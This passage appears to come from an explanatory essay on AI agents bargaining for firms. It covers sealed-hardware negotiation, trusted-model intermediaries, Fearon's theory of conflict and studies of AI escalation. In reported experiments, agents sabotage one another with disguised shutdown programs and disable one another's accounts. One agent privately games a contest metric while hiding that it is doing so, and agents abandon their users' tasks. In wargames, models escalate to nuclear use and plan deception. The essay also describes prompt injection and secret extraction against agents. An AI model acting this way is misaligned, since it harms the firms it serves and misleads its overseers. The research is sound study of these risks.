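The agents do not have to be perfect in this model. The investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example, the investor's expected profit stayed positive until the errors reached 0.6, where 1 is the value of the best possible idea. Without a budget cap, the profit disappeared at 0.4. These errors are random and average zero, but an inventor's agent that had learned to manipulate the investor's agent would push every error in the same direction. In practice, the investor should therefore set the budget no higher than it could afford to lose on a worthless idea.

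### Whether agents trust a sealed room

The model also assumes that the inventor's agent discloses everything once it is safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. Ten models each played the seller of ten inventions and answered a buyer's question under four conditions, with five runs of each, giving 2,000 answers. A judge model scored how much of the invention each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table gives the average scores for all ten models and for two that reacted very differently.

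| What the agent learned about its environment | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.294 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.569 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.163 |
| It is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had with an unproven claim and three disclosed less, and the average remained below half. An agent this guarded would probably lose deals that the hardware was meant to make possible. The agents also disclosed nearly 50% more when given only an unproven claim, which is dangerous if the claim is false. In this test the claim was part of the agent's instructions, so the result doesn't show how agents would react to the same claim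 from a counterpart.

Bottazzi and Park ran the test outside secure hardware, told the agents whether a simulated attestation had passed, and scored only one reply from each agent rather than a whole negotiation. A firm can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code verify the attestation before the agent receives the secret, and then telling the agent explicitly what to disclose instead of leaving it to judge. Clear instructions may be necessary, because language models in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had a confidential place to negotiate.

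### A trusted model in place of cryptography

The two firms could also share a single model that reads both sides' secrets and answers a question they have agreed on. Shumailov and colleagues propose this as a substitute for cryptography when a problem is too loosely defined to write as a formula. In their example, the millionaires' problem, both parties agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, a rule that the inputs must be whole numbers, and a rule that the output must be "first" or "second".

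That example needs no language model, but others do. Research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could find out whether a company stores personal data unsafely without seeing the company's code. The supplier and the manufacturer could ask whether any contract would suit them both, and the model could consider the launch and the rival quotes when answering.

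The idea works only if the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, both parties can verify which model, prompt and restrictions are in force, and the model is good enough at the task. Limiting the output is a strong protection, because a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" can reveal at most one yes-or-no fact per run, however badly it behaves. But the restriction doesn't determine which fact. A supplier that manipulated the model could make "yes" mean that the manufacturer has a launch coming up. Repeated runs would reveal more, so the number of runs must also be limited.

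Early evidence suggested that models were not competent intermediaries. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked it to check whether a proposed colouring ever gave two connected points the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. It wrote correct code for the check more often than that, which suggests that a model could interpret the problem and ordinary software could do the calculation. Much better models have since appeared, but greater capability can't give this approach the mathematical proofs that cryptography offers.

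Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. Its secure hardware stopped the server's operator from reading the data, but the model could still put secrets in its answers. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as answering questions about a confidential document. Given queries designed to extract secrets, the undefended models disclosed them in 49% to 100% of answers. Extra training, combined with a second model that checked every answer and rewrote the ones that leaked, reduced the rate to 4% or less.

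Checking an answer took about nine seconds and rewriting it another 29, a delay that would be acceptable in most negotiations. The researchers also made every answer take equally long to generate, because an observer could otherwise infer something from its length. The leak rates are lower bounds because they cover only secrets that an automatic tool had identified in advance, such as names, places, dates and phone numbers. A firm would itself have to add its price limit and every important detail of the curing step to the list of secrets.

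### False inputs, hardware flaws and the choice of host

None of these arrangements can verify that a firm has entered its true limit. The attestations in Duddu and He's system prove which input the program used, but not that the input was true. The manufacturer can instruct its agent to claim a limit of $75 inside secure hardware, just as it could in an email. *NDAI Agreements* avoids this difficulty because the investor's agent sees the idea itself and the model treats the inventor's fallback as known. It therefore offers a solution to Arrow's paradox but not to hidden price limits.

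The agents could check some claims if they had documents authenticated by a third party, such as bank records or a rival's signed quote. Other claims would remain uncertain. An agent can read how the curing step works but can't test whether the coating will last five years, so the buyer may still want a warranty.

The hardware can leak as well. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists demonstrated attacks on trusted execution environments that exploit cache timing, the instructions a processor executes in advance, and memory access patterns. Duddu and He exclude such attacks from the scope of their work. They ran their models on an Nvidia H100. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues had written that this chip did not protect the confidentiality of data in its own memory and could not guarantee that it had erased the data, so operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again.

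An agent inside the environment is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The supplier's agent might persuade the manufacturer's agent to write the launch date into the contract, and the manufacturer could not find out how that happened because the conversation would be deleted. For a similar reason, Bottazzi and Park could not have measured disclosure in a real sealed negotiation. Restricting the contract to fixed fields would make it harder to smuggle a secret out, but would also rule out some unusual terms.

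Verification may even help an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in practice requires open models and open software. The supplier would then know which model to practise its attacks on.

Shumailov and colleagues found no established standard for who should run the machine, and suggested a neutral host with clear agreements on data handling, access and disputes. Even a host that cannot read the conversation knows who is negotiating and when, and could cut the session off close to a deadline. A supplier acting as host would also have physical access to the hardware, which makes attacks on it easier.

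The parties must first negotiate which host, model and rules to use. For a routine order of coating, that effort may well outweigh the harm of the leak it prevents, and a fixed price or a simple arbiter would be enough. A licence for the curing step is a better candidate, because the supplier would otherwise have to either give the secret away or not sell it.

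## Why hidden information can turn a dispute into a conflict

Suppose the supplier refuses to license its curing step, and a year later the manufacturer starts making a very similar coating. The supplier accuses the manufacturer of copying the step and demands $100 million. A trial would cost each firm $10 million, so settling for the amount they expect a court to award would save them $20 million in total. Firms in this position still go to trial sometimes.

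Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight instead of settling. War is costly for both sides, so there should be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon argued that many common explanations, such as the lack of a world government or the hope of gain, don't account for the two sides' failure to reach that settlement. He thought the most convincing reasons for this failure between rational parties are that they hold private information and have an incentive to misstate it, or that they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

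### How the two firms end up in court

Suppose a court will award the supplier either the full $100 million or nothing, and both firms think the supplier has a 50% chance of winning. The supplier can then expect a trial to bring in $50 million minus $10 million in legal costs, or $40 million. The manufacturer can expect to pay $50 million plus $10 million in legal costs, or $60 million. Any settlement between $40 million and $60 million is better for both than a trial.

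Now suppose the supplier has evidence the manufacturer doesn't know about, and its real chance of winning is 75%. A trial is worth $65 million to the supplier, but the manufacturer still believes the chance is 50% and will pay at most $60 million to settle. So they go to court and spend $20 million between them. If both had known the real chance, any settlement between $65 million and $85 million would have been better for both than a trial.

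With these figures, a settlement becomes impossible once the supplier's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the manufacturer's estimate of that chance by more than 20 percentage points. This threshold is the combined legal costs divided by the amount in dispute. If the claim were for $1 billion and the costs stayed the same, a gap of just over two points would rule out a settlement.

A careful manufacturer would realise that the supplier knows more about its own evidence. Suppose the manufacturer thinks the case is equally likely to be strong, with a 75% chance of success, or weak, with a 25% chance. A supplier with a weak case would settle for $15 million, and one with a strong case wants $65 million. Offering $65 million always avoids a trial. Offering $15 million settles a weak case but sends a strong one to trial, which costs the manufacturer $85 million on average. The average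 cost of the lower offer is therefore $50 million, which is less than $65 million, so the manufacturer offers $15 million and accepts an even chance of going to court. It should offer $65 million only if it thinks the case is more than about 71% likely to be strong.

Fearon found the same trade-off for a country deciding how much territory to seize from a rival without knowing how willing that rival is to fight. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the rival gives in, but makes war more likely. Unless its own costs of war are too high, the country does best to accept some risk. *War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the lawsuit too, the same conditions can lead to a settlement or a trial, since the manufacturer makes the same low offer whether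 the case is strong or weak.

### Why the supplier's word is not enough

If the supplier tells the manufacturer that its case is strong, the manufacturer has no reason to believe it, because a supplier with a weak case would gain $50 million if the same claim were believed. Fearon showed that in his model, when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement doesn't change the other side's demand or the risk of war.

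His example is the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July, the German secretary of state wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, because Russia had a reason to give them whether or not it would fight.

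A warning is more convincing if it involves a sacrifice that a bluffer would avoid. Countries do this by mobilising troops or staking their reputation, and the supplier could do it by turning down low offers and preparing for trial. But preparing for trial spends money that a settlement would save, and Fearon points out that such signals can even make war more likely.

Proof would work better, and the supplier has production records that show the copying. But the records also describe improvements to the curing step that the manufacturer doesn't have. The supplier is willing to show the records to a judge who can restrict access to them, but not to the manufacturer's agent.

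Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have simply taken Japan's word for how good its army was, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

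Two agents with the same information could also disagree by more than 20 points if they judged it differently. Fearon leaves this out of his account because he assumes that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. That assumption may not hold when firms use different language models.

### When silence looks hostile

A firm may also misjudge what the other side intends. Suppose that, before the lawsuit, the supplier thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the manufacturer is copying its process. The supplier asks whether the manufacturer is developing a coating, and the manufacturer's agent refuses to answer. If a copier would always refuse and an innocent customer would refuse half the time, the supplier's estimate of the chance of copying should rise to one in three.

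The supplier might then suspend deliveries as a precaution. An innocent manufacturer would see this as unprovoked and might hold back a payment to protect itself, which would seem to confirm the supplier's suspicion. Political scientists call this pattern the *spiral model*. In its usual form, one country arms because it feels insecure, and its neighbour then feels threatened enough to attack.

Fearon considers this explanation incomplete, because two parties that don't want a fight could say so. A full explanation must also show why they wouldn't believe each other. In this case, one party would doubt the other's claim of innocence because a copier would make the same claim.

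In 1914, the German chancellor had a reason not to ask Britain directly what it would do in a war. He wanted to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria, which would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

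The manufacturer's usual protection, refusing all such questions, avoids raising suspicion only if the supplier knows that this is its policy.

### Threats that an agent cannot withdraw

Firms with no secrets from each other can still end up in court if both have committed to incompatible demands. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described bargaining as a contest in which each side tries to shape the other's expectations. He later argued that a party can make its position credible by handing the decision to a delegate. For example, if a car seller's agent earns a bonus only for selling at $10,000, a buyer is unlikely to get the agent to accept less.

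Suppose both firms know that the supplier has a 75% chance of winning, so both would prefer any settlement between $65 million and $85 million to a trial. The supplier gives its agent an irreversible instruction to refuse anything below $80 million. If the manufacturer learns of this in time, it should pay $80 million, because a trial would cost it $85 million. But if it has already irreversibly instructed its own agent not to pay more than $70 million, the agents cannot settle, even though both firms would prefer a $75 million settlement to a trial.

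Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses such incompatible commitments between AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at or above human level. A commitment works best if the other side learns of it before making its own, so each party has a reason to commit early, possibly before it knows enough to choose a sensible demand.

Economists have also studied the delays that inflexible positions cause. *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining* (Dekel, 1990) found that bargaining through an agent with restricted flexibility can create costly delays. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties that can commit themselves because conceding is costly. Parties familiar with each other agree immediately, but delay is possible in other equilibria.

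A firm can make such a commitment by adding one sentence to its software agent's instructions. The other side normally can't see that sentence, so it may not be persuaded to concede, but the sentence still prevents the agent from conceding. The firm should therefore either find a way to prove what the agent's instructions are or keep someone available who can change them. It should also tell the agent what a trial would cost, because an agent told only to hold out for $80 million has no reason to consider the $10 million in legal fees.

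If commitments do clash, the parties may still be able to limit the damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the same centre, describes conditions under which agents would each choose a procedure that leaves none of them worse off than if it had given in completely. In the lawsuit, giving in would mean accepting $70 million for the supplier and paying $80 million for the manufacturer, so the procedure would have to produce a settlement between those figures. Both firms would have to adopt it, and neither could respond to the reduced damage from a clash by demanding more. These results rest on assumptions that, according to the agenda, need more work.

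### Rules that feed on each other

A dispute can also grow because each side reacts to the other by a fixed rule. In 2011, for example, two Amazon sellers each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin large enough to buy one elsewhere if someone placed an order.

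Either rule makes sense for a single seller, but together they multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

every day. The cheaper copy was already listed at $1,730,045.91 when Eisen's lab found it. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Starting from there, the same two rules would have taken only about 51 days to bring the price back to its peak.

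Prices rose because the product of the two factors was above 1. If it had been below 1, prices would have fallen towards zero. Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in sanity check. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the rise.

The same arithmetic applies to *escalation*, in which each side answers the other with a more damaging action than its own last one. Suppose the supplier responds to any harm by doing 1.5 times as much, and the manufacturer responds with only 0.8 times as much. The harm still grows by 20% in every full exchange, so a dispute that starts with $10,000 of damage reaches about $62,000 after ten exchanges, even though the manufacturer always does less harm than it has just suffered.

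Hidden information can cause escalation even between firms that try to respond in proportion. If each firm overestimates by 20% the harm the other has done, the harm grows by 44% per exchange, from $10,000 to about $62,000 after five exchanges. A language model might recognise an absurd price, but models have also escalated conflicts in simulated turf wars and wargames. A firm can limit its own part in the escalation by capping the harm its agent may do, whatever the other side does.

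### Disclosing only what proves the case

The supplier could settle its dispute if it could prove the strength of its case without revealing the curing step. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the example of a country with a strong army and a hidden weak point. If inspectors can confirm the army's strength without finding the weak point, the country's rival learns how strong the army is through unravelling, and the two countries avoid war.

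This requires evidence that the other side can verify without learning the secret. For example, the supplier might have an email in which the manufacturer's engineer admits to the copying. As in Milgrom's model, the manufacturer should be sceptical about anything left out. A truthful disclosure can also benefit the party that makes it by changing the other side's behaviour. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), one player truthfully commits to a future move, which changes what its cautious opponent does and raises the player's own payoff from 2 to 3.

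### Disclosing on condition

Even a strong country does better to keep inspectors out if they would find its weak point as well as its strength. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose that the country let inspectors in only if its rival has already committed to dividing the disputed territory fairly and not exploiting the weak point.

The supplier's agent could likewise disclose the production records only to an agent that had bound the manufacturer not to use the curing step and to pay $70 million if the case proved strong or $20 million if it proved weak. Without disclosure, a strong case is worth $65 million to the supplier and a weak one $15 million, and the manufacturer pays $50 million on average. With conditional disclosure, the supplier gets $5 million more either way, and the manufacturer's average payment falls to $45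 million. A supplier with a weak case can't claim the $70 million, because it has to show its records. If it refuses to show them, it gets only the original offer of $15 million.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as it gives each party an expected payoff at least as high as the party could secure if the others punished it for refusing to cooperate. This includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted. The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's, which applies to parties who can report their private information but can't prove it.

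There is a risk of circularity if each agent will disclose only if the other does. One solution is to have each agent cooperate only with a particular program, but it would then reject a different program that behaves in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead let the programs simulate each other. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this slightly, gaining at most

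*u* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where *u* is the largest payoff available to any party. If that payoff is $100 million and ε is 1%, the limit is about $2 million.

The practical requirements are much harder to meet. Each firm needs proof that the program it inspected is the one that will act, and the inspection must not expose the program's secrets. The programs also have to understand each other's commitments and aim for the same settlement, even though several may seem fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough or can make strong enough conditional commitments. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side refused to disclose. Sealed hardware like that proposed for selling inventions could provide part of this. But the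 box can't undo commitments the firms made before using it.

### Asking a neutral expert or waiting

A neutral expert could make much of this machinery unnecessary. The expert would read the supplier's records and tell the manufacturer only that the case has about a 75% chance of success. The firms could then settle for between $65 million and $85 million, and the curing step would stay secret. Both firms would have to trust the expert's honesty and competence, and the expert would have to see all the relevant records, not just the ones that help the supplier. The manufacturer would also have to be willing to revise its own estimate. Sealed computation could replace the expert if software could judge the evidence.

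Waiting can also help, but not by itself. By Fearon's reasoning, a supplier's willingness to wait is evidence of a strong case only if waiting would cost more for a supplier with a weak case. If a year's delay costs both the same, a supplier with a weak case will also wait, since it could receive $65 million instead of $15 million. Delay is more useful if new evidence is likely to emerge, or if someone uses the time to check what the agents are doing. The two Amazon sellers had hours between price changes, but both went many days without checking them.

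A pause is also hard to maintain if either side gains by acting first. Suppose both firms again put the supplier's chance at 50%, but whichever files first can choose a favourable court and improve its chance by ten percentage points. The supplier could then expect $50 million after costs by filing first, and the manufacturer could limit its expected cost to $50 million by filing first. The range of settlements that both would accept rather than file first shrinks from $20 million wide to a single figure. Countries in this position may be unable to trust each other to wait, but the two firms can sign an agreement not to file during the pause, provided that a court will enforce it and their agents have the authority to sign.

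## Experiments in which AI agents escalated or made peace

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its own agents had grown increasingly suspicious of one another, as the two firms could, and had sabotaged one another over a routine programming job.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual computer. A Python program ran on a fourth, and Anthropic told each agent to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

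The instructions were incompatible, because the program could end up in only one language. An agent couldn't tell this from its own instructions and saw only that something kept interfering with its work. Every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing it on purpose, although the presence of another agent with a different task would have explained the interference. The agents began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others. Each agent was then really under attack, which gave it more and more evidence for its originally mistaken assumption.

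The sabotage also became more aggressive. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing versions, sometimes disguising these programs as harmless software or another agent's work. Such a program can keep a dispute going without any further decision by the agents, much as the two Amazon sellers' pricing rules did.

Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Claude Mythos 5 was the most peaceful of these, with 98% of its runs ending in a truce.

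That figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force more quickly. Damage done before a truce would matter to a firm. If the supplier's agent cancelled the manufacturer's order and apologised two hours later, the manufacturer might already have bought the coating elsewhere at a higher price.

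### What came before the truces

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained their goals to one another, often in notes they left with the code. They recognised that their instructions conflicted and that the other agents were not hostile. Then they removed their sabotage, apologised and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a program it had disguised.

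Unlike the parties in Fearon's account, these agents had little reason to misstate what they knew. Nobody had told them to keep their instructions secret, and disclosing them had little downside. Disclosure ended the suspicion, but the conflict remained because the program still had to be in one language. Asking a human was therefore a sensible way to stop.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider others' goals. Anthropic did not assign some agents to explain their instructions and others to stay silent, so the runs cannot show how much the disclosure itself contributed. An agent that explains its instructions may already be more inclined to stop fighting.

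In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest over whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. In its private reasoning, it told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents lost, accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

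A principal might not welcome that kind of peace. Suppose the supplier's and the manufacturer's agents disagree about whether a batch of coating is faulty and agree to let a laboratory test decide. The supplier's agent might propose a test at 100°C, knowing that the coating softens at 120°C and the product runs at 140°C. The manufacturer should approve the test before its agent accepts the result as binding.

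Agents also have to decide whether to believe an explanation. In another test, Anthropic had an agent choose between options such as travel routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A manufacturer's agent often has no other reports to check a supplier's claims against. If the supplier's agent says its instructions forbid delivery before May, that may be a real constraint or a bargaining tactic.

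### A collision without hostility

Agents can also ruin a shared system without suspecting one another. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

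Checking more often helps one agent if the others check rarely. When all of them check often, none gains an advantage and hardly any work gets done. Copies of the same model are especially prone to this problem because they tend to choose the same tactic. Anthropic saw it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

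If the coating ran short, customers' agents could flood the supplier's ordering system in this way. The supplier might mistake the requests for an attack and block its customers. It could avoid this by giving each customer a place in a queue and ignoring repeated requests. No one would have to disclose a deadline. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules, although agents that can talk to one another may also agree on prices.

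### Early simulated wars

Researchers have studied escalation mainly through simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents, all running on the same model, govern fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents exchanged messages and chose from 27 possible actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. The instructions said the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

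The researchers tested five models in three situations: one with no initial incident, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. The table shows the percentage of actions that were violent or nuclear when there was no initial incident.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
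| Claude 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65 | 7.08 |

GPT-3.5's agents took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions in each two-week simulation, though these were a small share of their nearly 600 actions. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its results are a poor guide to commercial products, but they suggest that this training makes a large difference.

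Every model escalated at the start, and none became significantly more peaceful over the 14 days. Military capacity grew in every situation, even though the agents could have disarmed. One GPT-3.5 agent ordered a full nuclear attack to remove a neighbour's new nuclear weapons, which its private explanation described as a threat. Rivera and colleagues also found sudden jumps in escalation that they could not predict from earlier events.

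These models are long out of date, and the countries they represented had conflicting aims even when no incident had occurred. Some countries were described as wanting to change the world order, and others as wanting to preserve it. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model privately assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly signaled what it would do, and separately chose an action. Both sides acted at the same time.

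The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne gave each rung a numerical score but showed the models only a description. A side gained territory by choosing a higher rung than its opponent, and a large enough lead ended the game. The program also simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level choice with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

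The first three columns of figures show the percentage of each model's games in which it reached at least a given level. The last column shows how often its action was within 50 points of its signal.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out attack | Full nuclear war | Action matched signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 | 50 |
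| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 | 75 |

According to Payne, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of an all-out attack. King's College London's announcement of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and says tactical use was less common. Both statements can be true, because a game counts towards Payne's figure if only one side uses the weapons. But Payne counts every action from the first tactical strike upwards on the escalation scale, and two of the higher actions are threats, so some games could count as nuclear use even though nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

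The accidents also inflate the figures. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals include their results. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, while GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower rung on the escalation ladder and an accident raised its choice to full nuclear war. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all three models appeared willing to use nuclear weapons without reservations in several scenarios. This overstates GPT-5.2's willingness, because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

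No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. The other side responded with a less aggressive move after only 77 of 285 conditional threats. Payne concludes that threats more often provoke escalation than compliance, but gives no comparable figure for turns without a threat, so the threats may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

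Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The result is still a good reason for the manufacturer to test its agent with six weeks left before the launch, as well as in open-ended negotiations.

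### What the models announced and what they did

Payne interprets many of the gaps between signals and actions as deliberate deception. When Claude's actions were low on the ladder, they matched its signals 84% of the time. They exceeded its signals 70% of the time in the middle of the ladder and 60% of the time near the top. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it once they are high.

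Part of that pattern may come from how Payne measures a match. Near the bottom of the ladder, 50 points can cover five rungs, while higher up a single rung can be worth more than 100. A model that always went one rung further than it had announced would therefore appear honest in a diplomatic dispute but deceptive in a nuclear one.

Accidents can also look like deception. On the decisive turn of one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical strikes and chose exactly that, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war. Payne's sequence of signals and actions lists full nuclear war as the model's action, and Payne describes the model as building a reputation for restraint and then suddenly striking. Under the detailed rules, the opponent couldn't have reacted to the announcement anyway, because each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn.

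The private reasoning is better evidence that the models sometimes meant to mislead. After one accident, Claude noted that its opponent did not know the escalation was unintended, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate one. After another, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. Either model could have announced the accident, which might have calmed the other side. Agents in the programming experiment made peace by explaining themselves. Payne selected these passages from about 780,000 words, so they show that the models could reason this way but not how often they did.

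Recognising a spiral did not always lead Claude to de-escalate. In one game, it observed that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described the spiral just as clearly but escalated sharply because it thought backing down would encourage its rivals.

### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

Payne's rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the scoring had no equivalent of the $20 million that the supplier and the manufacturer could save by avoiding a trial. A side that made a concession got nothing in return. The scenarios added pressure, and in one, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. A competent player might refuse to concede under those rules even if it would settle readily in a dispute where both sides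 could benefit.

A small replication supports this explanation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could propose any move rather than choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

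League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' disposition. They acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the question, and that their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose several hundred runs with a single model to separate the effect of assigned objectives from that of a fixed list of moves.

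Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on their training texts. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight. That is a fair objection to using the games to predict human wars, but it matters less to a firm that wants to know how a model will behave.

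The results suggest that both the model and the game affect whether agents escalate. In Payne's alliance scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of an all-out attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The rules were the same, so the difference came from the models or from chance. But League and Dawson's players became violent after one side's objective changed.

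*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same one again. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English.

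Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's experiment raises the same concern because its two rival powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Payne replies that models with identical briefings behaved very differently, and that simply imitating the Cold War would have led to careful crisis management.

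Payne did not have people play the same game, so the study cannot show whether they would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis involving the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

Some early evidence also suggests that users can reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple interventions in a 14-day wargame, again with 27 actions, and reports promising results. But it tested only one small model without safety training, and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their other goals. A firm would also need to know whether its agent still achieves its goals, since an agent can avoid every conflict by giving the other side whatever it asks for.

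### What applies to agents that represent firms

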